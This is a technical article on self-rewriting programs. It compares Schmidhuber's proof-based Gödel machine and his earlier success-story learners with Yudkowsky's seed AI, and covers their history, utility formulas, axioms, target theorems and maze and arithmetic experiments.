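# Gödel machines and seed AI: proof-based and insight-based approaches to self-rewriting programs

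## Two proposals for a program that rewrites itself

A self-rewriting program can change its own code while it runs. The Gödel machine and seed AI are two designs for such a program. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a machine that may rewrite any part of its code, but only once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" and in late 1999 defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its architecture.

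A program that rewrites itself needs an acceptance test, a rule for keeping or rejecting each proposed change. Most arbitrary changes to a working program break it. Others seem to improve it at first but do damage later, and the worst of these damage the code that would have detected the problem. The Gödel machine and seed AI differ mainly in their acceptance tests.

A self-rewriting program can test a change by measuring reward. Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm of the 1990s did this by making a change, checking whether reward then came in faster, and undoing the change if it did not. The Gödel machine uses formal proof instead. Before changing its code, it must prove a target theorem, which states that switching now has higher utility than continuing to search. Seed AI relies on understanding the design. The program keeps a change because it understands what the old code was for and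 can see that the new code does that job better, an ability it would have to acquire gradually. Measurement can test a change only after it has taken effect. Proof and understanding can be applied beforehand, but a proof depends on its starting assumptions, and the program's understanding can be mistaken.

### Where the designs came from

The idea of machines improving machines is older than either design. Its best-known version comes from the British mathematician Irving John Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in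 History of Information, *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*). Muehlhauser's timeline of early ideas on the subject, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), finds the same mechanism, not yet named, in a 1959 paper by Good.

Good's argument starts from a machine that is already better than every human designer. It doesn't cover weaker programs, and it gives no rule for telling a better design from a worse one. Good also wrote of a machine designing other machines, whereas Yudkowsky later explained "intelligence explosion" as the idea of an AI smart enough to rewrite itself. This difference matters for the acceptance test because a designer whose new machine turns out badly can still inspect the failure and try again, while a program that has overwritten itself with bad code may have lost the means of detecting the failure. In *Gödel Machine*, a lecture for the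 website Serious Science, Schmidhuber presented his design as, in a certain sense, a formalization of Good's informal remarks. It mainly adds the rule for comparing designs that Good's argument lacks.

Schmidhuber had been working on self-improving learners since his 1987 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich. The thesis applied genetic programming, which breeds programs by variation and selection, to the learning method itself. In 1993 he published a neural network that could change its own connection weights, and between 1994 and 1997 he and his colleagues built learners that could modify their own learning algorithms. He later criticized one of these early methods, the success-story algorithm, because it measured how useful past changes had been but did not necessarily favour provably optimal ones. He saw similar drawbacks in the others.

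Schmidhuber based the Gödel machine directly on the work of Marcus Hutter, who in 2001 and 2002 had described problem solvers that search for proofs about programs. Hutter's proof searchers could not improve themselves, so Schmidhuber made the searcher part of the code that the machine can rewrite. The first version of his report, from the research institute IDSIA near Lugano, Switzerland, appeared on 25 September 2003, and the fifth appeared in December 2006.

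Yudkowsky's texts came out over roughly the same years, but on mailing lists and websites. On 7 September 1998, in *Coding A Transhuman AI*, Yudkowsky (1998) announced "a fairly massive tome", about half complete, with "The Art of Seed AIs" among its alternative titles. He said the philosopher Max More had provoked it by challenging the claim that human-level AI implies AI beyond human ability. The table of contents already listed sections on self-enhancement, reflexive reasoning and goals. His definition of late 1999 added the design's central loop, in which the AI redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses that intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can build new infrastructure by nanotechnology.

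Version 2.0a of *Coding a Transhuman AI* followed on 18 May 2000, and Yudkowsky (2000) called its finished sections self-contained and complete. By August 2001 "General Intelligence and Seed AI" was also online. *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set modest first goals for the project. The parts should first work in isolation and then work together to produce a single thought, choreographed in every detail by the programmers beforehand. The milestones cover building a mind and do not include self-improvement. In February 2002 Yudkowsky guessed on a mailing list that building a seed AI would be 80% building general intelligence, 10% making it self-improving and 10% making it "Friendly", his word for an AI with benevolent goals.

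*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) gave the theory its academic form. The paper divides general intelligence into five levels (code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation) and ends with a part on the advantages an AI could have over evolved minds, including recursive self-improvement. The "seed" in "seed AI" is a primitive general intelligence that develops into a complex one. Yudkowsky expected an AI project to follow this path because even a very weak general intelligence is a tool for building the rest. Human evolution, by contrast, accumulated complex special-purpose machinery first and reached general intelligence last.

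Goertzel and Pennachin's collection *Artificial General Intelligence* (Springer, 2007) includes work from both programmes. Schmidhuber has two chapters in it. One surveys his work, with a short section on the Gödel machine, and the other describes the machine in full. The collection also includes Yudkowsky's "Levels of Organization", with its third part retitled "Seed AI". The editors describe Hutter's and Schmidhuber's contributions as a reasonable mathematical characterization of general intelligence, but not in itself a practical approach to building one.

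Schmidhuber and Yudkowsky disagreed about what sort of thing intelligence is. Schmidhuber saw it as a merit of self-referential proof systems that they yield "conceptually very simple" problem solvers. Yudkowsky blamed AI's past failures on the search for a single essence of intelligence, which he called "physics envy", and classed theorem proving among the standalone algorithms that are useful but no substitute for a mind. He was not responding to Schmidhuber's design, which appeared a year later, but his criticism is still relevant to it because the Gödel machine relies on one procedure for all self-improvement.

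### Utility, proof and self-description

A utility function is a formula that assigns a number to how well things go by a system's goals. Schmidhuber's standard choice for the Gödel machine is

u(s, Env) = E_μ[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the complete state of the machine, Env is the state of its environment, r(t) is the reward it receives at time step t, and T is its last time step. E_μ is the expected value, which is the average over possible futures, each weighted by its probability under a distribution μ. The machine may have only a set of candidate distributions that includes μ. Utility is the total reward expected from now until the machine stops.

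The machine's code is part of s, so a rewrite changes s, and the formula gives one value for the machine with the rewrite and another for the machine without it. Because the sum ends at T, slow computation leaves the machine less time to earn reward. Other formulas would also work, such as one that uses the worst case instead of the average. For a machine that must find a short route through a network, Schmidhuber suggests a single reward at time T, equal to 1 divided by the length of the best route found.

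An axiom is a statement that a formal system takes as given. A proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule of inference, and every statement in the list is a theorem. One of Schmidhuber's example axioms describes the instruction pointer, the number that identifies the processor's next instruction. Slightly simplified, it states that if the pointer holds n and the bit that signals a jump is 0, then one step later the pointer holds n + 1. If a second axiom states that at step 5 the pointer holds 12 and the jump bit is 0, it follows as a theorem that the pointer holds 13 at step 6. The derivation requires no insight, so a program can check it line by line. With enough axioms about the hardware, the initial contents of memory, the environment and the rewards, a program can derive theorems in the same way about its own future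 actions and the rewards they will bring.

To reason about itself, though, the program needs a description of itself, and it seems to have no room for one. A program that contained its own full text would have to contain the text of that text as well, and so on without end. The way out is to use one piece of text twice, once as an instruction and once as the material that the instruction works on. The following English sentence does it:

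Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys the sentence writes out that same sentence, including the quotation. Programmers have long used the same technique to write programs that print their own code, and Schmidhuber cites such programs to show that the Gödel machine's initial code can include a complete description of itself and the hardware it runs on. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who used the same technique in 1931. He coded statements and proofs as numbers, which let him build statements of arithmetic that refer to their own provability.

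The last basic notion is recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves itself in a way that also makes it better at further improvement. Alignment Forum's *Recursive self improvement*, a wiki entry on a site for AI alignment research, contrasts this with ordinary self-improvement, in which a system makes gains at a steady pace. According to the entry, if the system also gets better at finding gains, each step yields exponentially more than the one before. That claim is too strong as stated, because a better searcher finds improvements faster only if the remaining ones do not become harder to find at the same rate, and the definition alone does not settle whether they do. Yampolskiy's (2015) survey of the field, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, analyzes the computational limits on the process.

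### A slow list search

A small example helps compare the acceptance tests on equal terms. A program has a job that takes 10^9 steps, and it spends 30% of them, 3 × 10^8, in a slow routine that searches a list. Someone, or some part of the program, proposes a replacement that does the same work in half the time and takes 10^4 steps to install. If installed at the start, the replacement saves 1.5 × 10^8 steps, about 15,000 times the number needed to install it.

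The change remains worth making until very late. If the searches are spread evenly over the job, the replacement saves an average of 0.15 steps for each remaining step of the old program, so it saves more steps than its installation takes as long as more than about 67,000 steps remain. With 100,000 steps left, when the job is 99.99% complete, the replacement would still save 15,000 steps and take 10,000 to install.

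A person who already has these figures can decide from them, but the program must first establish them or something equivalent. It needs grounds to conclude that the new routine returns the same answers as the old one, that it is twice as fast on the lists that will come up, and that installing it leaves the rest of the code intact. Deciding also takes time. If the program must decide before it starts the job, any test longer than about 1.5 × 10^8 steps will take more time than the rewrite can save.

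The example adapts Schmidhuber's example of a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine. Schmidhuber used it to show that the machine need not calculate the utility of either option. It only has to prove which is higher, which may be easy when the rewrite saves far more time than it takes. His subroutine belongs to the proof searcher, the part of the machine that looks for further rewrites, so speeding it up is recursive self-improvement. If the list search is used only for the current task, the same rewrite is an ordinary speedup.

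### Whether a Gödel machine specifies a seed AI

Some writers treat the Gödel machine as a more precise version of seed AI. According to the wiki entry *Seed AI* on the discussion site LessWrong, which the Alignment Forum also carries, a Gödel machine "rigorously defines a specification" for an AI of this kind. The entry gives no argument for this claim, and LessWrong's editors have tagged the entry as out of date on another point, but it does describe what a specification would have to cover. In the Alignment Forum's September 2020 version, a seed AI must understand the purpose, syntax and architecture of its own program and be able to overhaul that program while preserving its original goals. An earlier version there was closer to Schmidhuber because it required a proof that the architecture preserves the utility function. Later editors dropped the word "proven" and required only that the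 system remain stable.

The Gödel machine can overhaul its code, and its axioms describe that code down to the last bit. It is less clear whether the machine understands the code's purpose. A complete description of what a list-search routine does at every step does not include what the routine is for, and a machine might prove that a replacement raises expected utility without what Yudkowsky would call understanding. It is also an open question whether rewrites that pass the proof test preserve the original goals over a long series of changes. Comparing how the two designs choose a rewrite and what happens to their goals tests the wiki's claim.

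## Schmidhuber's learners that undo changes which do not pay

Schmidhuber's first self-improving learner was based on genetic programming, in which a computer scores each program in a population on a task and builds the next generation from altered copies of the best. In ordinary genetic programming, a person writes the procedure that alters the programs, and it stays fixed. *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning, or on learning how to learn* (Schmidhuber, 1987) extended evolution to that procedure. One level of evolution produces programs for the task, a second produces better ways of altering them, a third does the same for the second, and so on. The thesis started from the view that a few algorithms cannot capture learning, which takes many strategies suited to different contexts.

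Schmidhuber (2017) labelled his 1987 thesis "First concrete RSI" (recursive self-improvement) in a list of his own work. Douglas Lenat had described a self-modifying learner by 1983, but Schmidhuber classes it separately because it needed occasional human help. The 1987 design uses selection as its acceptance test, keeping a breeding method if the programs it produces score well. Judging a method therefore requires running it for a while, and each added level multiplies the work.

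Schmidhuber's next design was a neural network. Such a network computes through connections between units, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. Training normally changes the weights by a fixed rule. In 1993 Schmidhuber, in *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix*, described a network whose own outputs can change any of its weights. Each connection has a binary address. One group of units gives the address of a connection to read, and that connection's weight arrives as an input one step later. Another group gives the address of a connection to change, and one more unit gives the amount to add. A network with 1,000 connections needs 10 units in each group, since 10 binary digits can distinguish 1,024 addresses. Special inputs carry the network's errors, so it can in principle compute weight changes from its mistakes. The rule for a change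 is

w(t+1) = w(t) + Δ(t) · g( ‖a − m(t)‖² )

Here w is the weight of a connection, a is its address, m(t) is the address that the network puts out at step t, and Δ(t) is the amount of change. The function g is 1 when the two addresses match and close to 0 when they differ. Because g is smooth, calculus gives the effect of each starting weight on the total error. After each training sequence, a standard method called gradient descent adjusts the starting weights to lower the error. Training therefore favours starting weights that lead the network to change itself in useful ways.

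The network applies its self-changes immediately, without testing them. The only check is gradient descent, which adjusts the starting weights after the sequence ends and which the network cannot change. The number of values gradient descent must store grows with the square of the number of connections, so 1,000 connections need about a million values. Schmidhuber also warned of many local minima, settings that any small adjustment makes worse even though better ones exist elsewhere. He called the network a thought experiment, meant to show that such a network is possible, and reported no trials of it.

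### The success-story algorithm

Neither design kept a record of which self-changes had helped. Schmidhuber added one in work that began with the 1994 technical report *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*. The setting is reinforcement learning, in which a learner acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards. Its policy is everything in it that can change, typically the probabilities with which it chooses its next instruction. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Schraudolph (1997), in *Reinforcement learning with self-modifying policies*, call a policy self-modifying if it also contains the changeable parts of the learning algorithm. The learner has a single life, during which the clock is never reset, and time spent on learning counts like any other time.

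Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997) give the full procedure in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*. The procedure uses a stack, a list that grows and shrinks only at the top. The stack holds copies of old parts of the policy, along with checkpoints that each consist of a time and the total reward up to that time.

1. The learner acts according to its policy. Before an action changes the policy, a copy of the parts about to change goes onto the stack.
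2. From time to time an evaluation begins. It computes the average reward per step since the newest checkpoint and compares it with the average since the checkpoint before. If there is no earlier checkpoint, it uses the average since the start of the learner's life.
3. If the first average is higher, the changes stay. The algorithm adds a checkpoint for the current time, and the learner carries on.
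4. If the first average is not higher, the algorithm uses the saved copies to restore the policy as it was at the newest checkpoint. It removes that checkpoint and repeats the comparison with the next one down. When none is left, it adds a checkpoint for the current time and the learner carries on.

Write R(t) for the total reward up to the current time t, and t₁ to t_k for the checkpoints that survive, from oldest to newest. After each evaluation they satisfy the success-story criterion:

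R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(t₁)]/(t − t₁) < … < [R(t) − R(t_k)]/(t − t_k)

Suppose an evaluation takes place at step 100, when the total reward is 30 and the stack holds checkpoints from steps 40 and 80.

| Counting from | Reward | Steps | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 100 | 0.30 |
| Checkpoint 40 | 22 | 60 | 0.37 |
| Checkpoint 80 | 6 | 20 | 0.30 |

The learner earned 16 units of reward between steps 40 and 80, or 0.40 a step, and its rate dropped to 0.30 afterwards. Its average since checkpoint 80 is therefore lower than its average since checkpoint 40, which is 0.37, so the algorithm undoes the changes made after step 80 and removes that checkpoint. The average since checkpoint 40 is higher than the average since the start, which is 0.30, so the algorithm keeps the changes made between steps 40 and 80 and adds a checkpoint for step 100. In general, a checkpoint passes exactly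 when the learner has earned reward faster since that checkpoint than it did between the previous checkpoint and that one.

A change that survives one evaluation can still be undone later. Suppose no reward arrives in the next 50 steps. At step 150, the average reward since checkpoint 100 is 0, so the algorithm undoes any changes made after that checkpoint. The average since checkpoint 40 has fallen to 22/110, or 0.20, which no longer exceeds the average since the start (30/150, also 0.20). The algorithm therefore also undoes the changes it kept at step 100, returning the learner to its original policy.

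The averages run up to the present because an early change may bring no reward by itself but lead to better changes later. All the reward that follows then counts towards its average. The test takes account of recursive self-improvement in this way, but it can't distinguish a change that made later progress possible from one that merely came before it.

The policy cannot alter the test or the stack, so even if a bad change ruins the learner's way of learning, the code that restores the old policy stays intact. But the policy can influence when evaluations happen. In one version, an instruction ends a series of self-changes and sets how many more non-zero rewards must arrive before the next evaluation. Schmidhuber and his co-authors noted that a learner can use this instruction to put off evaluation for a while.

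### Experiments with mazes, keys and arithmetic

According to Schmidhuber and colleagues, learners of this kind solved a complex task solely by modifying themselves, in an environment with far more states than most in the literature. The environment was partially observable, so the learner's inputs did not fully reveal its situation. The article with Wiering describes such a task from a 1996 report by the group. Two agents move around a 600 by 500 pixel area with obstacles. One agent has to find a key and open a door for the other, which has to go through, find a second key and open a second door. One of them must then reach the goal. If every pixel counts as a position, each agent has up to 300,000 positions and the pair has up to 90 billion, before counting directions, keys and doors. The agents can sense objects only within 50 pixels in front of them. The agent that touches the goal receives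 5 units of reward and its partner receives 3. There are no other rewards.

At first the agents reached the goal about once in 300,000 cycles. Within 130,000 trials, or about a billion cycles, the average trial became 60 times shorter (mean of four simulations). Several versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each situation, could not solve the task. That comparison does not show how much undoing changes contributed, because the agents also differed from Q-learning in other ways.

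The maze experiments by Schmidhuber and colleagues separate the undoing of changes from the rest of the learner. They use Levin search, which tests candidate programs in rounds. Each program gets running time in proportion to its probability, and the total time doubles each round. Simple programs are therefore tested early, and no program can run forever.

The first maze experiment tested Levin search without any self-modification or undoing. The maze measured 39 by 38 fields, of which 952 were free, while an earlier maze that the article cites had only 23 free fields. The agent could sense only whether the way ahead was blocked and whether the fields to its left and right were free. Levin search took 97,395,311 steps to find a program for the shortest route, which was 127 steps long. Six times, the program moves the agent forward to the fifth consecutive opening on the left and then turns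 it left. Random search and two versions of Q-learning with limited inputs did not solve the maze within a billion steps. A version of Q-learning that could identify every field needed only 694,933 steps on average, about 1/140 as many as Levin search. According to the article, its methods gain little in simple mazes that standard methods already handle.

The second maze, of 23 by 23 fields, had seven goals at increasing distances from the start. The learner first had to find the nearest four, then five, six and finally all seven, with ten rounds for each set. The researchers compared plain Levin search with an adaptive version, which makes the instructions of each successful program more probable, and with the adaptive version combined with the success-story algorithm. When all seven goals first came up, plain Levin search needed about 27.8 million steps. The adaptive version needed 289,000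 if it kept what it had learned from the smaller sets, and the success-story algorithm reduced this to 230,000. Over the whole experiment, undoing changes roughly halved the adaptive version's total, from 1.82 million steps to 873,000, but most of the gain over plain search came from adapting the probabilities.

These figures use the best learning rate for each method, where the learning rate is the size of the adjustment after a success. With the success-story algorithm, the learner solved all the tasks at every rate tried between 0.01 and 0.95. Without it, a learner that kept its experience between sets succeeded only at low rates and failed to reach many goals at high ones. At the end, 63 changes remained in force with the algorithm and 996 without it.

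In one case, undoing changes helped the learner find the sixth goal. Its solution for the fifth goal had made its probabilities fit that goal too closely, and a long time then passed without enough new reward. The algorithm undid some of the changes, which made jump instructions more likely again. These instructions repeat parts of a program, and the sixth goal needed a program that used them.

The researchers supplied the learning method in the two maze experiments, but in a third experiment the learner had to assemble its own from simple instructions, one of which raises the probability of a chosen instruction by 15%. It started with x + y and moved through harder formulas to (x + y − z)⁸, earning reward only if its answer was within 0.0001 of the correct value. After about 100 million trials it computed the last formula almost perfectly. The researchers estimated that random search would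 need about 10¹⁷ trials, a billion times as many, but this is a weak baseline because random search gets no help from the easier formulas. The learner made about 500,000 self-changes, of which only about 200 remained in force at the end. It used the self-changing instruction much more often early on than near the end, when there was little left to learn.

### What measured reward does not guarantee

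The criterion guarantees only that the surviving changes were followed by faster reward up to the latest evaluation. A learner that never changes satisfies it trivially. Schmidhuber and colleagues did not claim that the method finds the best policy or improves at any particular speed, and they pointed out that the learner has only one experience to judge each change by.

With so little evidence, luck can decide the outcome. Suppose the learner in the worked example receives 3 extra units of reward after step 80. The averages at step 100 are then 0.33 since the start, 0.42 since checkpoint 40 and 0.45 since checkpoint 80. These are in the required order, so the algorithm keeps a change it would otherwise have undone. If the learner keeps receiving 0.30 a step, an evaluation at step 110 or later corrects the mistake. With 30 extra units, the same change would survive for 300 steps. Bad luck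 can just as easily make the algorithm undo a good change.

Delay causes similar errors. Suppose the program with the slow list search receives reward steadily as its job progresses. The faster routine raises its rate of reward by about 18%, but the program receives nothing during the 10,000 steps of installation. The average since the change overtakes the earlier average only after about 67,000 steps, so any evaluation before then undoes a useful rewrite. If the whole reward comes at the end of the job, every average is 0 until then and no change passes the test. Schmidhuber and his co-authors acknowledged that unknown delays leave no good general rule for when to evaluate, so they let the policy influence the timing. The advantage of the test is that it requires no knowledge of how the routine works. It checks the routine's answers only through their effect on reward.

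Between evaluations, the method assumes that changes which have survived so far will remain useful, but even an accurate measurement describes only the past. If the tasks become easier for some unrelated reason, the most recent changes get the credit, and if the tasks become harder, the method may undo good changes. It can still work on harder tasks, as another of the group's experiments showed. Three agents chased one another, each gaining 1 for a catch and losing 1 when caught. The chase became harder for each agent as the others learned, yet all three built up lasting changes because their average losses shrank. If reward keeps falling whatever the learner does, no change can survive. The group accepted that all transfer of learning between tasks depends on regularities that most conceivable sequences of problems lack. *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* suggests that learning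 from experience may work in the real world because a short algorithm runs the world.

In *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, Schmidhuber (2020) wrote that he developed the proof-based Gödel machine because the success-story algorithm does not guarantee optimal changes. The 2006 version of the Gödel machine report adds an argument about time. Trying out a behaviour may take the rest of a learner's only life, whereas a proof about the outcome might take much less time. These arguments concern what each method can guarantee, not whether a proof-based machine would earn more reward in practice. Schmidhuber also suggested that any of the older learners could supply the Gödel machine's initial policy, which would act in the environment while the proof searcher looked for something better.

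## How the Gödel machine decides to rewrite itself

The success-story algorithm keeps its test out of the learner's reach. In a Gödel machine the test is part of the software, and the machine may rewrite it like any other part. Schmidhuber gave the machine a single life of T time steps. At each step the hardware performs one elementary operation on the machine's state s, a string of bits that holds all its programs and data. A fixed function F determines the next state from the current state and the environment:

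s(t) = F( s(t−1), Env(t−1) )

Schmidhuber explained in his lecture for Serious Science that any ordinary computer becomes a Gödel machine when loaded with the right software, and that it still cannot compute anything that an ordinary computer cannot.

### The parts of the starting program

The starting program, p(1), consists of a problem solver and a proof searcher, which share the machine's time in a fixed ratio. The problem solver reads inputs from the environment and produces outputs, such as control signals for a robot. It can start with any existing method, even a poor one. Schmidhuber named Q-learning as one candidate in *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners*.

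The proof searcher runs proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs. It searches programs because a short program with a loop can write a very long proof, which a search through all proofs in order of length would take much longer to reach. The initial searcher uses a form of Levin search and undoes whatever each technique wrote when that technique's time runs out.

A technique uses three named pieces of storage. The first, proof, holds the proof the technique has written so far. The second, switchprog, holds the candidate rewrite, a program that can change almost anything in the machine when it runs. The third, switchbit, is a single bit that starts at 0. Setting it to 1 begins an unstoppable transfer of control to switchprog. The machine therefore only has to decide whether switchbit should be 1, given what switchprog currently holds, rather than choose directly among all possible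 changes to its code.

The permissions differ sharply between a proof technique and a switchprog that has passed the test:

| Part of storage | Can a proof technique change it? | Can switchprog change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Problem solver, axioms, proof searcher | No | Yes |
| Switchprog, proof, temporary storage | Yes | Yes |
| Switchbit | Only through the instruction check() | Yes |
| Clock, inputs and other hardware variables | No | No |

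Proof techniques can read all of the storage, including the code of the searcher that is running them, but they cannot damage the rest of the machine. This protection matters because the searcher tries techniques in the order it generates them, and most are useless programs.

### What the axioms describe

A proof about the machine's future has to start from statements about the machine and its surroundings. Schmidhuber divided these axioms into six kinds.

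1. Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the state from one step to the next. The rule for the instruction pointer, given earlier, is one of them.
2. Reward axioms determine which inputs count as reward or punishment, and what each computation and each physical action costs. In one example, the total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain pair of input bits is 11.
3. Environment axioms restrict how the environment can respond to the machine's outputs.
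4. Uncertainty and string-manipulation axioms are the standard rules of arithmetic, probability and statistics, with rules for handling strings of bits.
5. Initial state axioms give the contents of storage at step 1, for example that bits 7 to 9 were 010.
6. Utility axioms express the machine's goal as a formula.

The environment axioms can be weak or strong. A weak one might state only that the inputs come from some unknown probability distribution that a computer could calculate, while a strong one might describe an environment that the machine can predict completely. Stronger axioms make more theorems provable, but they are more likely to be false.

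Formal proof can work in an uncertain world because a theorem can be about a probability. One of Schmidhuber's sample theorems concerns ten particular bits of state and input. Whenever they have certain values, there is a step among the next 15,597 or so at which a particular six-bit input arrives with probability above 0.998. Machine learning researchers similarly prove theorems about expected rewards.

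The initial state axioms describe the program that contains them. The program can avoid circularity by storing a routine that produces any one of these axioms on request, instead of a list of them all. A machine with a million bits of storage has about 5 × 10¹¹ true statements of the form "bits m to n held z at step 1", far more than it could hold. The routine needs the starting contents of storage, including its own text, which a program can reproduce using the technique of the self-printing sentence. The description stays true when the machine changes, because it concerns only step 1. Schmidhuber did not require it to be complete, since many theorems about the machine's behaviour depend on only a few parts of its starting state.

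### From an axiom to a rewrite

Proof techniques can calculate freely in their temporary storage, but only six instructions affect the proof, switchprog or switchbit. (The list in *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners* has five, without delete-theorem.) A successful technique, which starts with an empty proof, might use them in this order:

1. get-axiom(n) generates the nth axiom and adds it to the proof.
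2. state2theorem(m, n) reads bits m to n of the machine's present state and adds their contents to the proof as a theorem, labelled with the time of reading.
3. apply-rule(k, m, n) applies the kth rule of inference to theorems m and n and adds the result. One such rule derives B from the two theorems "A" and "if A then B". If the rule does not fit the theorems, the machine stops the technique.
4. delete-theorem(m) removes a theorem to free storage. Later steps can no longer use it.
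5. set-switchprog(m, n) copies a piece of the technique's temporary storage into switchprog, where it becomes the candidate rewrite.
6. check() tests whether the last theorem is a target theorem. If it is, and there is enough time, the rewrite begins.

A real technique would repeat the first few instructions many times, and it could choose the candidate rewrite much earlier.

The only lines a technique can add to a proof are axioms, correct inferences from earlier lines, and observations of the machine's state, so no invalid theorem can enter it. Even a technique made of random instructions produces only valid proofs, though most of the theorems are useless. The instruction check() therefore only has to test the form of a proof's last line before accepting it.

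A validly derived theorem can still be false if it follows from a false axiom. Schmidhuber also allowed axioms that let a teacher supply theorems without proof, through specially marked inputs. This can greatly speed up the search, but he warned that it may be dangerous. Anyone who controls those inputs can put a false theorem into the proof.

Proofs rarely use observations, but running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it outputs. Observations also let the machine use what it has learned from the environment since it started. However, the machine's state keeps changing while the machine reads it. In Schmidhuber's example, a proof technique calls state2theorem at step 7,770,000 and gets a theorem about bits 6 to 9 at step 7,775,555. The machine spends the 5,555 steps in between checking that the bits are readable and reading the clock. It cannot directly read the current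 instruction pointer, because the reading routine keeps changing it. A fixed check rejects such requests, but the machine can sometimes work out the missing values from its code.

### The target theorem

The utility function u is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until its last step T. In some versions, Schmidhuber replaced T with the expected lifetime, E_μ(T | s, Env), which makes explicit that the machine can gain by lasting longer. One of his examples is a robot that needs at least a litre of petrol an hour and has to find hidden petrol depots. It earns reward in proportion to its lifetime, up to 100 years, so it has reason to avoid cliffs as well as to look for fuel.

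The target theorem compares two values of this function:

u[ s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁) ] > u[ s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁) ]

The symbol ⊕ means that the state stays the same except for the bit specified after the symbol. The formula means that the machine can expect more reward over the rest of its lifetime if it starts running switchprog at step t₁ than if it keeps its current program and continues searching.

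The step t₁ lies slightly in the future because checking and switching take time. When check() finds a target theorem, it checks whether there is still time to set switchbit before t₁. If not, it exits and the machine carries on. If so, it sets the bit, waits until the clock has passed t₁ and hands control to switchprog. The starting program has no other way of setting switchbit or running switchprog.

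To reach a target theorem, a technique could first prove a prediction about the state at t₁, such as that switchprog will hold a certain program and that p will still be unchanged. The prediction must leave open whether switchbit will be 0 or 1. The technique could then prove that the inequality holds in every state that fits the prediction, and combine the two results with a single use of apply-rule.

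The right-hand side describes a machine that does not switch now but keeps its searcher running, so it may still find a better rewrite, or the same one again a little later. The technique has to prove that switching now is better, on average, than continuing the search. Both sides start at t₁, so time already spent on the search counts on neither.

In the lecture for Serious Science, Schmidhuber described the condition more loosely as getting more reward per time after the rewrite than before. The formula instead compares two possible futures, with and without the rewrite, and ignores past reward. If the environment is getting harder, a rewrite can therefore pass even if reward falls afterward, as long as it would have fallen further without the rewrite. The success-story algorithm might undo the same change.

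### What the Global Optimality Theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem states that whenever the machine runs a switchprog because it has proved a target theorem, the utility of starting that switchprog is higher than the utility of waiting for the searcher to produce another. This addresses the concern that a machine that carries out the first rewrite it can justify would settle for a small gain and miss a larger one. The theorem applies to any utility function that the machine's formal language can express, and it assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from them.

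The proof is short. Switchbit has two values, so the machine can either run the current switchprog or continue searching until it finds something better. The utility of continuing already reflects the benefits of every rewrite the searcher might find later and the time needed to find it. If continuing were at least as good as switching, the target theorem would be false, and the machine could not have proved it.

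Suppose a candidate would bring an expected 100 units of reward if the machine ran it now. If it waited, the searcher would later find another that brings 120, but the delay would reduce the reward by 30. Waiting is then worth 90, so the target theorem for the first candidate is true and the machine may act on it once it has a proof. If the delay reduced the reward by only 5, waiting would be worth 115, so the target theorem would be false and the machine would go on searching.

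"Globally optimal" is a strong name for this result, which adds little to what the target theorem already states. Much better rewrites may exist, but they do not count against the current one if the searcher would never find them or would find them too late. A bad searcher makes the condition easier to satisfy, because waiting for it to find something better is worth less. The rewrite is the best available relative to the machine's initial utility function, axioms and searcher (or its present searcher, if an earlier rewrite has replaced the initial one).

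The axioms must be consistent, because every statement follows from a contradiction. With inconsistent axioms, the machine could prove a target theorem for any rewrite, including one that destroys the machine. To guarantee real improvement, the axioms must also be right about the hardware, the environment and the rewards. A machine whose axioms are consistent but describe the wrong environment can prove that a rewrite is useful in that environment and then carry it out in the real one.

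The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will find any useful rewrite. It holds trivially for a machine that never proves a target theorem. Schmidhuber acknowledged that for some environments and utility functions no target theorem is provable, which follows from known results on undecidability.

In other cases the proof is easy. Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, described a machine whose problem solver is one of Hutter's general methods, which begins with a very long set-up phase that brings no reward. If the environment gives a reward for every press of a lever, a short proof from simple axioms shows that the machine should abandon the set-up and start pressing the lever.

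### Ties and later rewrites

Schmidhuber also proposed a relaxed target theorem, in which ">" becomes "≥". The machine then changes itself as soon as it has proved that the change will not make things worse. The optimality theorem now guarantees only that switching is at least as good as waiting. Any proof of the strict inequality also proves the relaxed one.

The difference matters when a short delay would not lower utility. Schmidhuber used the relaxed version for an agent that finds its fridge empty at 8.00 pm, half an hour before the shops close. The agent has no time to plan every detail, but it can prove that it should set off now and work out the route on the way. Suppose that leaving at 8.01 would be just as good, and that the searcher would certainly propose the trip again by then. Under the strict rule the target theorem is false at 8.00, so the agent waits until further delay would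 lower utility. Under the relaxed rule it can leave at once. However, the relaxed rule also allows changes that achieve nothing, provided the time they take does not lower utility.

A rewrite can replace the proof searcher itself, and the new searcher might later make destructive changes. Schmidhuber's answer is that the utility on the left-hand side of the target theorem includes all reward up to step T, whatever code is running by then. If the new searcher would later ruin the machine, that utility includes the losses, which can make the theorem false.

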